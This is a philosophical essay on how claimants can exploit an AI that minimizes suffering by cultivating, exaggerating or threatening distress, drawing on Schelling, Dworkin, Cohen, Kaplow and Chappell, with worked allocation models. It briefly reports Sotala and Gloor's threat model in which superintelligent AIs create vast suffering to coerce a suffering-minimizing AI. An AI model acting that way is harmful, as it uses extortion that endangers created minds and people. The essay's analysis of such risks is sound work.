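# Cultivated, inflated and threatened distress as ways to exploit an AI that minimizes suffering

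## What an agent that minimizes suffering rewards

A suffering-minimizing objective is a goal that ranks outcomes only by how little suffering they contain. A person or charity can adopt such a goal, and a developer could build it into an AI. An agent that acts on it is a responder, which gives resources or concessions in response to suffering. Anyone who stands to gain from that response is a claimant. Most claimants are in distress and want help. But the cause of the suffering doesn't affect the ranking, and the responder often has little to go on except what claimants tell it. A claimant who wants more resources or concessions therefore has a reason to become more distressed, exaggerate their distress, or threaten further distress.

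The problem is much older than AI. Political philosophers call a version of it the problem of expensive tastes, and it also arises in economists' work on aid and strategists' work on threats.

### Three routes

An office has one quiet room, and an AI that minimizes suffering decides who uses it. An employee takes up serious listening to recorded music, spends two years training an ear for faint sounds, and afterwards finds the hum of the open-plan floor hard to bear. This is cultivated distress, meaning real distress that a person has because of a taste or sensitivity they chose to acquire. The employee now gets the room more often and colleagues get it less, and the employee also has whatever pleasure the sharper ear gives at home. People who acquire a demanding taste are mostly not thinking about how it will affect others, but an agent that minimizes suffering rewards them whether or not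 they planned it.

Inflated distress is distress reported as greater than it is, as when someone with a mild backache calls it agony to get the one good chair. Nobody feels the exaggerated part of the pain, but a colleague with a worse back loses the chair. The exaggeration can work because the responder cannot observe how much pain anyone feels. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point about bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), where he wrote that each side needs to convey its values with some truth but can also gain by deceiving. Honest people face a related problem, since a prisoner tortured for secrets they do not have cannot prove that they don't have them.

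Threatened distress is suffering, one's own or another's, that someone says they will cause unless the responder gives way. A child uses it by threatening to hold their breath until a parent buys sweets. Schelling defines a threat as a declaration that one will do something in a given situation that one would plainly prefer not to do if that situation arose. Schelling's example is a breakfast guest who threatens to blow their brains out over your new suit unless you hand over the last slice of toast. Schelling uses "warning" for cases in which the speaker would have reason to act that way anyway and is passing on true information. A neighbour who says that your drums will keep them awake is giving a warning, which a responder should want to hear.

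Threatened suffering has not yet happened when the responder decides. If the threat works, nobody suffers, and the responder gives up the toast to the claimant. If it fails and the claimant carries it out, the suffering is real and falls on whomever the claimant picked. Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century history of India on the Bhats and Charans, bards who carried bullion through country where a strong escort would not have protected it. A bard who met robbers would announce what he was going to do, then gash his own limbs. If that failed, he would stab himself in the heart, or cut off his child's head first. The robbers usually gave in because they feared the guilt of shedding sacred blood.

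The child in that story has no say and nothing to gain. Someone other than the sufferer can also benefit from suffering when no threat is involved. Topan (2026), in *A World Without Violet*, imagines an AI whose makers have built it to suffer intensely whenever it sees the colour violet. If the AI's suffering matters morally, creating it gives a new reason to remove violet things from the world. Topan calls this "moral hijacking" and compares it with the breeding of pugs, whose short snouts obstruct their breathing and leave many owners feeling bound to pay for surgery. In a more harmful example from the same piece, an interest group gets the political result it wants by creating AIs that suffer when exposed to particular political views.

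One commenter on Topan's post objected that tinted glasses would help the sufferer without changing anything violet in the world. Topan replied that the argument assumes there is no such easy solution. When relief takes few resources, others lose little if a claimant gets more of it, so a claimant can exploit the agent only when the relief is something other people also want.

Several of these cases involve what we can call manufactured suffering, which is real suffering that someone produces or threatens because they expect a response to it. The interest group's AIs and the bard's dagger are examples. The music lover is an example only if the quiet room was part of the plan from the start. Inflated distress never counts, because the extra suffering does not exist.

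### Two claimants and ten units of relief

A small model shows how lying about distress and actually cultivating it benefit a person differently. Suppose A and B each have distress d = 10, and the responder has 10 units of relief to divide between them. Someone with distress d who receives r units of relief suffers (d − r)²/2. Because suffering grows with the square of unrelieved distress, a unit of relief does the most good where the most distress remains. Total suffering is therefore smallest when A and B have equal distress left over. Since they start with equal distress, each gets 5 units and suffers 12.5.

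If the responder believes that A's distress is a and B's is b, then by the same reasoning it gives A 5 + (a − b)/2 units, as long as that lies between 0 and 10. Each extra unit of apparent distress in A therefore moves half a unit of relief from B to A. The responder could come to believe that A's distress is 14 either because it is or because A says so.

| Case | Relief to A | Relief to B | A suffers | B suffers | Total |
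|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have 10 and report 10 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| A's distress really rises to 14 | 7 | 3 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 49 |
| A has 10 but reports 14 | 7 | 3 | 4.5 | 24.5 | 29 |

The responder does the same thing in the last two rows, and B is equally badly off in both, but A's outcomes differ. Lying cuts A's suffering from 12.5 to 4.5. Becoming more sensitive nearly doubles the original 12.5, because A takes on 4 units of distress and receives only 2 more units of relief. So overstating distress reduces a person's own suffering. Cultivating real distress benefits only someone who also wants the resources for their own sake or enjoys the pleasures that come with the taste.

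A can also report more than 14. If A reports 20 and B reports honestly, A gets all 10 units and has zero suffering, while B's suffering is 50. If B then reports 20 too, each gets 5 units again, and the responder has learned nothing about either of them.

With only two people, cultivation adds more to A's suffering than it usually would. Suppose instead that A is one of a hundred people who each have distress 10, and that the responder has 500 units, so that everyone again gets 5 and suffers 12.5. If A's distress really rises to 14, the best division leaves every person with 5.04 units of unrelieved distress instead of 5. A now receives 8.96 units, almost 4 more than before, and suffers about 12.7, an increase of 0.2. Each of the other ninety-nine loses 0.04 of a unit, which they may not notice. A still suffers slightly more than before, but in a large group even a weak liking for the resources,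 or for the taste, is enough to make cultivation worthwhile.

These results depend heavily on the square. If suffering were simply d − r, a unit of relief would do the same good anywhere, and the responder would have no reason to shift any towards A, whether A had cultivated the distress or invented it. The claimants exploit the responder's tendency to help most where most distress remains, which is also a large part of such a responder's appeal.

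One reason to cultivate distress, even though lying about it yields much more, is that a real sensitivity survives an inspection that would expose a lie. Schelling describes a similar tactic in a house sale. The seller will take anything above 10, one buyer values the house at 15, and another values it at 25. The keener buyer might pay the other to stay out of the bidding, but that payment can be worth at most 5. If the weaker buyer signs a binding commitment to buy at 20, and to keep or destroy the house, unless the keener buyer hands over a large share of the savings, the weaker buyer's true top price rises, and so does the limit on the payment. The signed commitment is much harder to doubt than a buyer's claim about what the house is worth to them. As a responder gets better at catching false reports, more of the remaining advantage goes to people who have made their reports true.

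Threatened distress does not fit in the table, because its success depends on whether the responder believes the threat and on how bad the consequences of giving in would be.

### Judging the response and judging the rule

The responder makes no mistake in the second row of the table. Given that A's distress is 14, a split of 7 and 3 leaves total suffering at 49, while an even split would leave it at 53. Act-level evaluation judges each response by its own consequences, taking the suffering before the response as given. Policy-level evaluation judges a general rule of response by all its consequences, including the behaviour the rule invites. If A acquired the sensitivity only because relief follows distress, a rule of even splits, known in advance, would have removed A's reason to acquire it, and total suffering would have stayed at 25. The rule adds 4 to total suffering if A cultivates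 the distress regardless and prevents 24 if it deters A, so in this example it reduces expected suffering if the chance of deterring A is greater than one in seven. Both kinds of evaluation use the same objective, but one treats the responder as choosing a single division of relief and the other as choosing a standing practice that claimants can see and plan around. Telling a responder to minimize suffering does not settle which kind to use.

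### Why build such an agent

The usual argument for giving an AI a suffering-minimizing objective starts from how hard it is to specify everything people value. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, proposed that safety work concentrate on identifying and avoiding the futures we least want, an approach Gloor calls "fail-safe". Sotala and Gloor (2017) developed the idea in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. Human values are complex, so getting an AI to share them may require getting many details right. Preventing it from bringing about vast suffering looks much easier, and Sotala and Gloor think nearly all plausible value systems would want at least that. Among other things, they suggest a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks.

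Sotala and Gloor warn in the same paper that if an AI's fallback goal were something like reducing suffering, and several superintelligent AIs existed at once, the others could have an incentive to create large amounts of suffering to coerce it. They also list extortion among the ways an AI might come to create suffering minds on a large scale. They don't estimate how likely any of this is, but even without an estimate, the argument is a reason to choose a fallback goal carefully.

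Interest in giving suffering more weight has continued since. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, the forum users jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) urge developers and policymakers to put the prevention of suffering first and to assess how AI systems affect it. A developer could do both without building an AI that only minimizes suffering. Critics worry about the related goal of total utilitarianism, which holds that the right act maximizes pleasure minus suffering, summed over all sentient beings. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that many people who shape the values of leading AI models lean towards this view. It supports this mostly by listing personal and professional ties to the effective altruism movement, which are weak evidence of what any actual model pursues.

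Maximizing welfare has the same weakness. If welfare is just the absence of suffering, maximizing it is the same as minimizing the totals in the table, so every number carries over. An objective that also counts pleasure can be exploited in another way, because it favours whoever gains the most welfare from each unit of resources. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster" is a being that gains so much more from resources than others lose that utilitarianism seems to require giving it everything. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call such beings super-beneficiaries and think conscious software could qualify for several reasons, including low running costs, fast subjective time and more intense pleasure.

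Shulman and Bostrom argue that the problem extends beyond utilitarianism and that "most reasonable views are in fact susceptible, to various degrees". Under a view that forbids every violation of rights, public aid may still go where need or benefit is greatest, so new claimants with strong needs will reduce what everyone else can claim. After reviewing the main ethical theories, Topan similarly concludes that utilitarianism is highly vulnerable to moral hijacking, contract-based views resist it better, Kantian ethics has the strongest safeguards, and none is immune. I would not rely heavily on the exact ranking, which depends on how one reads each theory, but the variation is plausible because the theories differ in how much weight they give to welfare.

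Claimants can also multiply. Digital minds can be copied quickly, so a basic income open to them on equal terms could soon run out of money, as Shulman and Bostrom point out. The two ask what people would do if anyone could pour garden debris into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes. They guess that societies would preserve the babies' claims and restrict the parents, perhaps by requiring them to post a bond large enough to cover each child's needs before creating it.

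## The view that suffering counts whatever its cause

A hand burned on a dare hurts as much as a hand burned by accident. Some people conclude from this that a responder should treat cultivated distress like any other distress of the same intensity, however the person came to have it.

### Pain and its history

Hedonistic utilitarians, who measure welfare by pleasure and pain alone, have long held a similar view. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took as a fundamental principle that "all pain is to be avoided". More than a thousand years earlier, the Buddhist scholar Shantideva resolved to dispel other people's pain "based on the fact that it is pain". Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, quotes both and builds an argument on the same idea.

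The argument has two premises. The first is that suffering is bad by its nature, so anyone in extreme suffering can't help concluding that it ought not to be happening. The second is that the badness of extreme suffering is of a different order from anything else, which makes reducing it the most important thing we can do. Vinding admits that no argument can prove either premise and that only experience can confirm them, much as nobody can learn what red looks like from a description. If the badness lies in how the experience feels, a person's history can't change how bad it is. For example, two headaches that feel the same are equally bad even if one was caused by drinking.

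Vinding rejects the view that a person's suffering gives only that person a reason to act, arguing that suffering is a fact about the world whoever has it, and that it is inconsistent to treat mine as bad and yours as neutral. Vinding also questions the line between persons. I don't now feel the pain I will have next year, any more than I feel yours, so it is unclear why my future pain should have a special claim on me. This matters for chosen distress, because anyone who says "you brought it on yourself" assumes that the person who made the choice and the person now suffering are the same in a way that makes it fair for one to bear the consequences of the other's choice.

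In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik applies a similar thought to consent. He considers someone who calmly agrees to be tortured for a large reward but, during the torture, would give up anything to make it stop. Tomasik thinks there is no impartial way to decide between the two judgments, and chooses to "side with the agony of those in the moment of torture". If pain still counts when the sufferer explicitly consented to it, it surely counts when it resulted from choosing a hobby. But Tomasik has little objection to small pains that the sufferer, while feeling them, would agree to keep bearing for a later benefit. The music lover who winces at the office hum but still wouldn't give up the trained ear probably feels pain of this kind, so the argument supports counting that pain much less strongly than it supports counting agony.

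A further argument is that refusing to help isn't neutral. Vinding asks whether we would accept a hundred dollars in exchange for someone else being tortured for an hour. Few of us would. Vinding then asks whether we would give up a hundred dollars to prevent an hour of torture that will otherwise happen. Many people feel less obliged to do this, although the outcomes are practically the same, and Vinding attributes much of the difference to a bias in favour of omissions. By the same reasoning, a responder that denies the music lover the quiet room leaves a real sufferer unhelped, and the refusal can't undo two years of ear training. Any good it does has to come from its effect on other people, or on what the same person does next.

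These arguments establish that suffering is bad whatever its cause, but not that the cause is irrelevant to who should get scarce resources. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) draws a parallel distinction about pleasure. Most of us accept that any pleasure has some value. Welfarism, the view that we can judge a state of affairs entirely by how well off the people in it are, adds that pleasures count only according to their intensity. The pleasure of discriminating against others then weighs as much as an equally intense pleasure in food or work, which Sen finds far more doubtful. Similarly, a person tormented by a neighbour's equal rights is really suffering, and we can regret that and still give it less weight than a toothache.

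In the Foundational Research Institute's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), Gloor defines suffering-focused ethics as a family of views that place "primary or particular importance on the prevention of suffering", and adds that most of them recognize other values too. Vinding likewise says that giving suffering a foremost priority doesn't commit anyone to strictly minimizing it. An agent whose only objective is to minimize suffering has no other values, so it can't discount the tormented neighbour's suffering on grounds of fairness. It can only look for a way to relieve the torment that causes less suffering than taking away someone's rights.

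Of the three, Gloor has discussed exploitation, in the warning written with Sotala about coercion between AIs. Neither Tomasik's essay nor Vinding's two premises cover people who would produce suffering for gain.

### Distress that is costly to relieve

Defenders also answer the charge that they reward expensive tastes by pointing out that a rule that minimizes total suffering can do the opposite. An expensive taste is one that makes a person need more resources than others to reach the same level of welfare. Philosophers, including Dworkin (1981) in *What Is Equality?* and Cohen (1989) in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, mainly used such tastes to attack equality of welfare, the view that resources should be shared so that everyone's welfare is equal. People often extend the charge to utilitarianism. Prospect's review of Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue*, for example, holds that "welfarist"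 or utilitarian approaches ensure special treatment for people with expensive tastes.

Take A and B again, each with distress 10, and a responder with 10 units of resource to divide. So far, one unit of resource has relieved one unit of distress for either of them. Suppose A now needs 2 units of resource for each unit of relief. If A receives x units and B receives the rest, A is left with 10 − x/2 of unrelieved distress and B with x, so total suffering is (10 − x/2)²/2 + x²/2. This is smallest when x = 4, which leaves A with distress 8 and B with 4. A little more resource would then reduce suffering equally for either of them, because it would relieve half as much distress for A as for B, but A's distress is twice as large. A rule that equalizes suffering instead sets 10 − x/2 equal to x, and gives A 6.67 units.

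| Rule | Resources to A | A suffers | B suffers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total suffering | 4 | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Smallest total of squared suffering | 5.68 | 25.6 | 16.1 | 41.8 |
| Equal suffering | 6.67 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

When both people were equally hard to relieve, each received 5 units under all three rules. By becoming harder to relieve, A therefore gets one unit less under the first rule and 1.67 units more under the last. The middle rule squares each person's suffering before adding it up, which gives extra weight to whoever is worse off.

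The legal economist Louis Kaplow (2006) states the general result in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*. Under a utilitarian regime, a person whose taste reduces the good that each unit of resource does them will also receive fewer resources, so acquiring the taste is "doubly undesirable". Only fully equal welfare would leave people indifferent to acquiring it. In the two-person example, even a rule of equal suffering leaves A worse off. A gets an extra 1.67 units, but is harder to relieve, so A's suffering still rises from 12.5 to 22.2. This is partly because there are only two people to share the burden. With a hundred people and 500 units, the same rule would give A 9.9 units and leave A suffering 12.7, hardly more than the original 12.5. Minimizing total suffering would give A about 0.2 of a unit and leave A suffering 49.

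Lying about how much it takes to relieve one's suffering also fails under the total-minimizer. Suppose there are two people again and A falsely claims to need 2 units for each unit of relief. The total-minimizer cuts A's share to 4 units, so A suffers 18 instead of 12.5. Under equal suffering, the same lie brings A 6.67 units and cuts A's suffering to 5.6. The reply therefore applies to some inflated distress as well as cultivated distress.

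Kaplow adds that a utilitarian regime would encourage people to acquire inexpensive tastes. If A needed only half a unit of resource per unit of relief, the total-minimizer would again give A 4 units, but those 4 would now remove 8 of A's 10 units of distress. That would leave A with 2 units of distress and B with 8, both better off than at the start.

### The same rule applied to a disabled person

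The arithmetic is the same if A is harder to relieve because of an illness. Sen made this complaint about utilitarianism, using the example of a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Maximizing the sum of utility gives the pleasure-wizard more income, so the disabled person gets less utility from each unit of income and also gets fewer units. In the hundred-person case above, if A's nerves respond poorly to every available painkiller, the total-minimizer gives A almost no help because A is harder to relieve, which is the same reason it resists expensive tastes.

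Sen accepts that many disabled people gain more than others from an extra unit of income, because a wheelchair can greatly improve their lives, and that utilitarianism would then favour them. His objection concerns people who are worse off overall and also gain less from each extra unit. When everyone converts resources into welfare equally well, maximizing total welfare also produces equality, but Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity" because the equality is only a by-product of people being alike.

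Defenders of minimizing total suffering can correctly answer that the resources withheld from A relieve more suffering elsewhere. But then they can't present the low share for expensive tastes as a judgment about responsibility or a punishment for extravagance. The total-minimizer gives the wine lover less only because relief takes more resources, and it gives the kidney patient less for the same reason.

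Giving priority to the worst off avoids Sen's complaint. The strictest version, which Sen calls leximin, ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, then breaks ties by the welfare of the second worst-off, and so on. In the two-person model it gives the same result as equal suffering. It would help the disabled person, but also people who, in Sen's words, need to be "deluged in champagne and buried in caviar" to reach an ordinary level of welfare.

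Leximin also ignores how much each side stands to gain or lose. It ranks welfare levels of 3 and 2 above 10 and 1, just as it ranks them above 4 and 1. It ignores how many people lose, too. Sen considers a milder rule that gives the worse-off person priority only when a single other person's interests are at stake. But he proved that this rule implies leximin in full if the ranking works for every possible set of welfare levels and compares two outcomes only by the welfare in them. In the example of the hundred people, if A needs 100 units of resource for each unit of relief, leximin gives A just over half of the 500 units, and total suffering comes to about 2,800. If A got nothing, it would be about 1,260.

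The priority view lies between these extremes. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1991) distinguishes it from a concern with equality for its own sake. On this view a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can still take precedence. The middle row of the table is one example. Such a rule penalizes an expensive taste if it gives the worse off only a little extra weight, and rewards it if it gives them a lot. If we raise each person's suffering to the power of 1.35 before adding, instead of squaring it, A gets almost exactly 5 units, and a lower power gives A less. Kaplow's *Optimal Policy with Heterogeneous Preferences* similarly finds that when the government can observe people's preferences, the best income tax on those who get more utility from goods may be higher, lower or the same, depending on the kind of preference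 difference and on how strongly society favours the worse off.

A designer therefore can't make a responder generous to disabled people and strict with extravagant people just by adjusting the weight it gives to the worse off. The rule would need information besides how much people suffer and what relief costs.

### A higher starting level of distress

Kaplow's result also depends on an expensive taste lowering the good that each unit of resource does. A taste can be expensive in the philosophers' sense without doing that, because it may instead leave a person with more distress to relieve.

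The music lover is an example. An hour in the quiet room removes the hum as completely as it would for anyone else, but it now relieves more distress. This is the earlier case in which A's distress rises to 14 and the total-minimizer gives A 7 of the 10 units. The rule of equal suffering and any rule that gives extra weight to the worse off would do the same, because when both people's distress is equally easy to relieve, all these rules bring them to the same level of unrelieved distress. The technical reply therefore doesn't help the defender in this case.

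Many real tastes both increase distress and make it harder to relieve. Someone who develops a taste for fine wine may become more miserable at an ordinary dinner and also need a more expensive bottle to feel better. If A needs 2 units of resource per unit of relief and starts with distress d, the total-minimizer gives A 0.4d units, which is more than half of the 10 available once d passes 12.5. At a distress of 14, A receives 5.6 units from the total-minimizer, about 8 under the rule that squares suffering, and 9.3 under equal suffering. Needing twice the resources for each unit of relief reduces what A can get from a total-minimizer, but a large enough rise in distress more than makes up for it.

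A still suffers more than before in all these cases, and Kaplow calls choosing an expensive taste "prima facie irrational" for that sort of reason. But the extra suffering won't deter people who want the taste or the resources anyway, or who gain from somebody else's distress.

An AI that concentrates on severe suffering is harder to exploit. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, note that suffering-focused views are usually concerned mainly with severe suffering, not with discomforts. Few people will cultivate agony to get a quiet room. But if only severe suffering brings a response, the result is worse when someone is willing to inflict it on a third party. Vinding's own principle is stricter. It gives even a split second of suffering that the sufferer finds unendurable priority over any amount of suffering that the sufferer finds endurable. Vinding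 softens this in practice, since we usually can't tell whether someone's suffering is unendurable, and long endurable suffering tends to become so. Taken literally, though, the principle puts a claimant who finds their suffering unendurable ahead of everyone who finds theirs endurable.

### The utility monster

Nozick's utility monster is the extreme case of a being with a high claim on resources. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he objected that utilitarianism seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

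Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we can't really imagine Nozick's monster. To justify leaving billions of people in misery, its life would have to be millions of times as good as the best life we know of. A responder that counts only suffering has a simpler reply, because the monster gains happiness and has no further claim once its pain is gone. If it turns resources into relief very efficiently, it will soon need no more of them.

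A monster in pain is different, because there seems to be no limit to how much suffering one life can contain. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) imagines a being that can't die and suffers immensely at every moment of an arbitrarily long life. Any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torturous agony. Chappell asks who should get a large pile of resources that nobody yet owns, and thinks it very plausible that all of it should go to the monster. Restricting the question to unowned resources avoids objections about rights and excessive sacrifice. Chappell finds it much less obvious, but still defensible, that the monster should also get resources people already hold, even if those people die as a result.

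If it doesn't trouble us that one being in agony can outweigh everyone else, we can't object to Nozick's case simply because one individual outweighs everyone else. Chappell suggests that either we fail to imagine unlimited happiness or we are reacting to how well off Nozick's monster already is, as the priority view would predict. But the priority view may allow a similar monster. Chappell cites Theron Pummer's point that if one being is far enough below the rest of us, a strong priority rule may justify great harm to everyone else for the sake of its slightest relief.

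Some people would still prefer to spread help around. In a case a referee put to Chappell, the monster has a wellbeing of −220 and nine others have −200. There are ten resources, each worth two points to the monster or one to anyone else. Giving the monster everything brings all ten to −200, while giving out one each leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199. The first division is 9 points better in total and leaves everyone equal, so it is hard to see what favours the even split beyond treating people identically when their needs differ. I find Chappell persuasive on this.

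A finite amount of distress is enough for the monster to take everything. Among our hundred people with 500 units and equal costs of relief, A takes all 500 once A's distress reaches 510, because A then has as much distress as anybody else even after receiving them. The total-minimizer, the priority rules and the rule that puts the worst off first all give this result. The other ninety-nine get nothing, and each suffers 50 instead of 12.5.

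If A's condition is an accident, Chappell's case gives good reason to accept that outcome, at least for resources nobody owns. Chappell and Nozick both take the monster's capacities as given and don't ask where it came from. Suppose instead that somebody made it suffer and can sell or use whatever the responder sends to relieve it. Its agony is just as real and as urgent to relieve, but the person who caused it stands to gain 500 units by doing so.

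## The view that people answer for distress they chose to acquire

Many egalitarian philosophers would distinguish the wine lover from the kidney patient by asking whether each chose to acquire distress that is so expensive to relieve. On their view, the wine lover's misery is real, but the wine lover should bear the cost of it.

### From Arrow's gourmet to Louis

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls measured how well off people are by their primary goods, which are things such as income and liberty that are useful whatever one wants from life. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Arrow (1973) pointed out that two people with the same income would then count as equally well off, even if one is satisfied with water and soy flour and the other is desperate without plovers' eggs and very old claret. Arrow added the more serious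 example of a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as anyone else, and who would still count as equally well off as a healthy person with the same income.

Rawls (1982), in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, left the hard problem of serious medical needs for later and answered the case of the gourmet. In his version, one person is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, while the other is "distraught" without expensive wines and exotic dishes. The example includes distress, and Rawls doesn't question that it is real. He replies that people have some part in forming their own preferences. People with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them to the income they could expect, and he thinks it would be unfair to give them less to spare others the results of poor foresight or self-discipline.

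This only works if the gourmet could have developed different tastes, and Rawls says he assumes people can revise their aims in light of what they can expect to have. The best-known example in the debate makes that assumption easy to grant. Dworkin's character Louis starts with no special cravings, but deliberately cultivates a taste for plovers' eggs and ancient claret, and then needs them to reach an ordinary level of welfare. If justice requires equal welfare, everyone else must give up something to bring him back to their level.

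It isn't obvious why anyone would do what Louis does. Kaplow doubts that an expensive taste leaves anyone better off, and this applies to Louis too, since other people's money only brings him back to an average level of welfare that his claret has slightly lowered. Louis may have misjudged how the taste would turn out, in which case he is less responsible for the result than the example suggests. Or he may get something that the measure of welfare leaves out.

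Dworkin's explanation is that Louis is trying to make his life better in some way. This fits the essay's more general point that almost nobody pursues only enjoyment, and that people differ in how much discomfort they will accept for the sake of other things. Louis may think a life with a trained palate is better even if he enjoys it no more than his old one.

A responder that counts only suffering leaves out even more, because it ignores the music lover's better evenings at home. Those evenings might outweigh the discomfort at the office. If they do, a full account of welfare leaves nothing to compensate. The responder would compensate the discomfort anyway, even though the music lover may regard the trade as a good one.

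### What Arneson and Cohen would compensate

Dworkin concluded that egalitarians should give up on equal welfare and equalize resources instead. In 1989 the philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen both argued for a smaller change. Arneson's principle, equality of opportunity for welfare, requires that people have equal chances of welfare but allows differences in welfare that result from their choices. As Cohen explains it, people have no claim if they freely gambled for a gain in welfare and lost, wasted chances that others took, or gave up comfort for an ideal. Such views are called luck egalitarianism because they hold that justice requires correcting disadvantages due to bad luck but not those due to a person's own choices.

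Cohen thought opportunity for welfare was still too narrow, and gave the example of a man with two misfortunes. His legs are paralysed, and most egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without first asking how unhappy he is. They would give one even to Dickens's cheerful Tiny Tim. The man can also move his arms better than most people can, but doing so causes severe pain afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. Egalitarians would want him to have the medicine too, although he can move his arms without it. Cohen therefore proposed equal access to advantage, where advantage includes both welfare and resources, and access depends on a person's own capacities as well as on outside opportunities.

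When people didn't choose their pain, this view supports helping them much as a suffering-minimizer would. Cohen gives the example of people who feel the cold badly and need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as others. He also describes Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul, who loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul hates fishing and couldn't have helped hating it. Under Dworkin's equality of resources, Paul would get nothing, because he could afford to fish as easily as Fred does, but Cohen would subsidize his photography. In our office, a colleague born with painfully acute hearing would have a full claim to the quiet room, while the music lover would have only the claim they had before the training.

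Cohen doesn't think Louis deserves criticism. People develop expensive tastes for all sorts of reasons, and that is their own business, but nobody else has to pay for it. He is more critical of a shopper who buys food at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, because they can't be bothered to walk to the market. Cohen thinks making other people cover this avoidable waste exploits them.

That is an objection about fairness, and it doesn't depend on deterring anybody. In our earlier example, an even split of relief was worthwhile only if it was likely enough to stop A from cultivating distress. But Cohen would refuse A the extra relief even if A would have acquired the sensitivity anyway and nobody else would ever hear of the refusal.

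A rule against compensating people for tastes they chose to acquire can be too strict. Dworkin's character Jude begins with very modest desires, reads Hemingway, and acquires a taste for bullfights. He then needs more money than before to reach an average level of welfare, but still less than other people need. Equality of opportunity for welfare would keep Jude poor, because he could have avoided acquiring the taste. Cohen sees no manifest injustice in giving him the money to travel to Spain, since he would still have fewer resources than others and no more welfare.

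The same thing can happen with distress. Suppose B has distress 10, and A started with 6 but has cultivated a sensitivity that raises it to 10. A responder that ignores the cultivated part still treats A as having 6, so it gives A 3 of the 10 units of relief and B 7. A then suffers 24.5 and B 4.5, although A is now no more demanding than B. If Cohen is right about Jude, an even split would probably be fairer.

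### Tastes that rest on a judgment of value

People who choose a taste aren't always responsible for how expensive it becomes. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, imagines Steve and Harry, who each have £10 when a hamburger costs £2 and a steak costs £10. Harry gets 10 units of welfare from each hamburger, so he can get 50 units. Steve gets 10 units from a steak and only 1 from a hamburger, so he can get at most 10. Steve deliberately acquired his taste for steak, but suppose he did so when steak also cost £2 and couldn't have foreseen the price rise. Cohen made clear in *Expensive Taste Rides Again* (2004) that such a person has a claim to compensation, because he isn't responsible for the expense. Similarly, someone who trained their ear while working in a silent building isn't to blame for the distress that noise causes them after the firm moves to an open-plan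 floor.

In the same essay, Cohen made a larger change by distinguishing brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from tastes that rest on a judgment that something is valuable. He argued that if people develop an expensive taste because they think its object is worth caring about, we can't reasonably expect them not to have developed it, or to get rid of it now, so they should be compensated even though they chose it. On this view, someone who trained their ear out of love for music may have a claim to the quiet room after all.

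Dworkin draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He thinks that if someone approves of their own taste, it is part of who they are, and they can't treat it as a handicap that happened to them. He makes an exception for cravings that a person wishes they didn't have. According to Knight, he also thinks Louis has a weaker claim than someone who tries an expensive pleasure on a whim and gets hooked, because Louis acted deliberately. Cohen had already answered part of this in 1989. He argued that someone who loves an obscure kind of music usually doesn't regret the taste, only that it happens to be expensive, and that they can take responsibility for the taste without taking responsibility for its cost.

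Dworkin also objects, to Arneson's principle as well as Cohen's, that the tastes we cultivate grow out of earlier tastes that we didn't cultivate. Louis wanted to become the kind of person who loves claret, but he didn't choose to want that. If every taste is ultimately unchosen and people are owed compensation for unchosen tastes, then Louis is owed compensation for his, and equality of opportunity is "equality of welfare under a different name". Cohen replied that the principles would still differ even if Dworkin were right about where tastes come from. That seems correct, because a principle that refuses compensation for real choices differs from one that never refuses it, even in a world without real choices. But the two principles would divide resources in the same way in such a world, so an AI following Cohen's would be as easy to exploit as one that equalized welfare.

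Knight objects to the distinction between brute tastes and tastes based on judgment. He looks for a taste that someone chose without any judgment of value behind it, and has trouble finding one. Suppose Jerry acquires a taste for Diet Coke. If he set out to acquire it, he must have seen some point in doing so. If he only wanted to know what it was like, he judged that worth finding out. Even if he picks his drinks by rolling dice, he values living that way. And if he drank it on pure impulse and never considered acting otherwise, he was hardly responsible for the result. If it is wrong to disadvantage people for following their own judgment, then people should be compensated for nearly all of these tastes, and Cohen's revised view comes very close to equality of welfare.

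Knight's argument is persuasive, and it matters for exploitation because claimants who cultivate distress as part of a plan also act on a judgment, namely that the quiet room is worth having. Cohen hints that he would refuse people who develop expensive tastes out of snobbery, but Knight finds this puzzling because snobs also act on what they value. Cohen's 1989 view gives a better reason to refuse the planners, which is that they take unfair advantage of other people. That reason depends on the purpose of the distress, so it does not apply to someone who sincerely loves music.

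Cohen also considered people who suffer because of their beliefs and wouldn't want to be without the suffering. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, someone's religion makes them feel guilty. They may never have chosen the religion, but they think they ought to feel guilty, so it would be odd for them to ask for compensation. In response, Cohen limited his principle to disadvantages that people didn't choose and would choose not to suffer from. He wasn't fully convinced that the believer should get nothing, though, and suggested that if we think the belief is false and see it draining their life, we might still give them priority for scarce recreational facilities. A suffering-minimizer would help the believer whether or not they thought they ought to feel guilty.

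### How much responsibility

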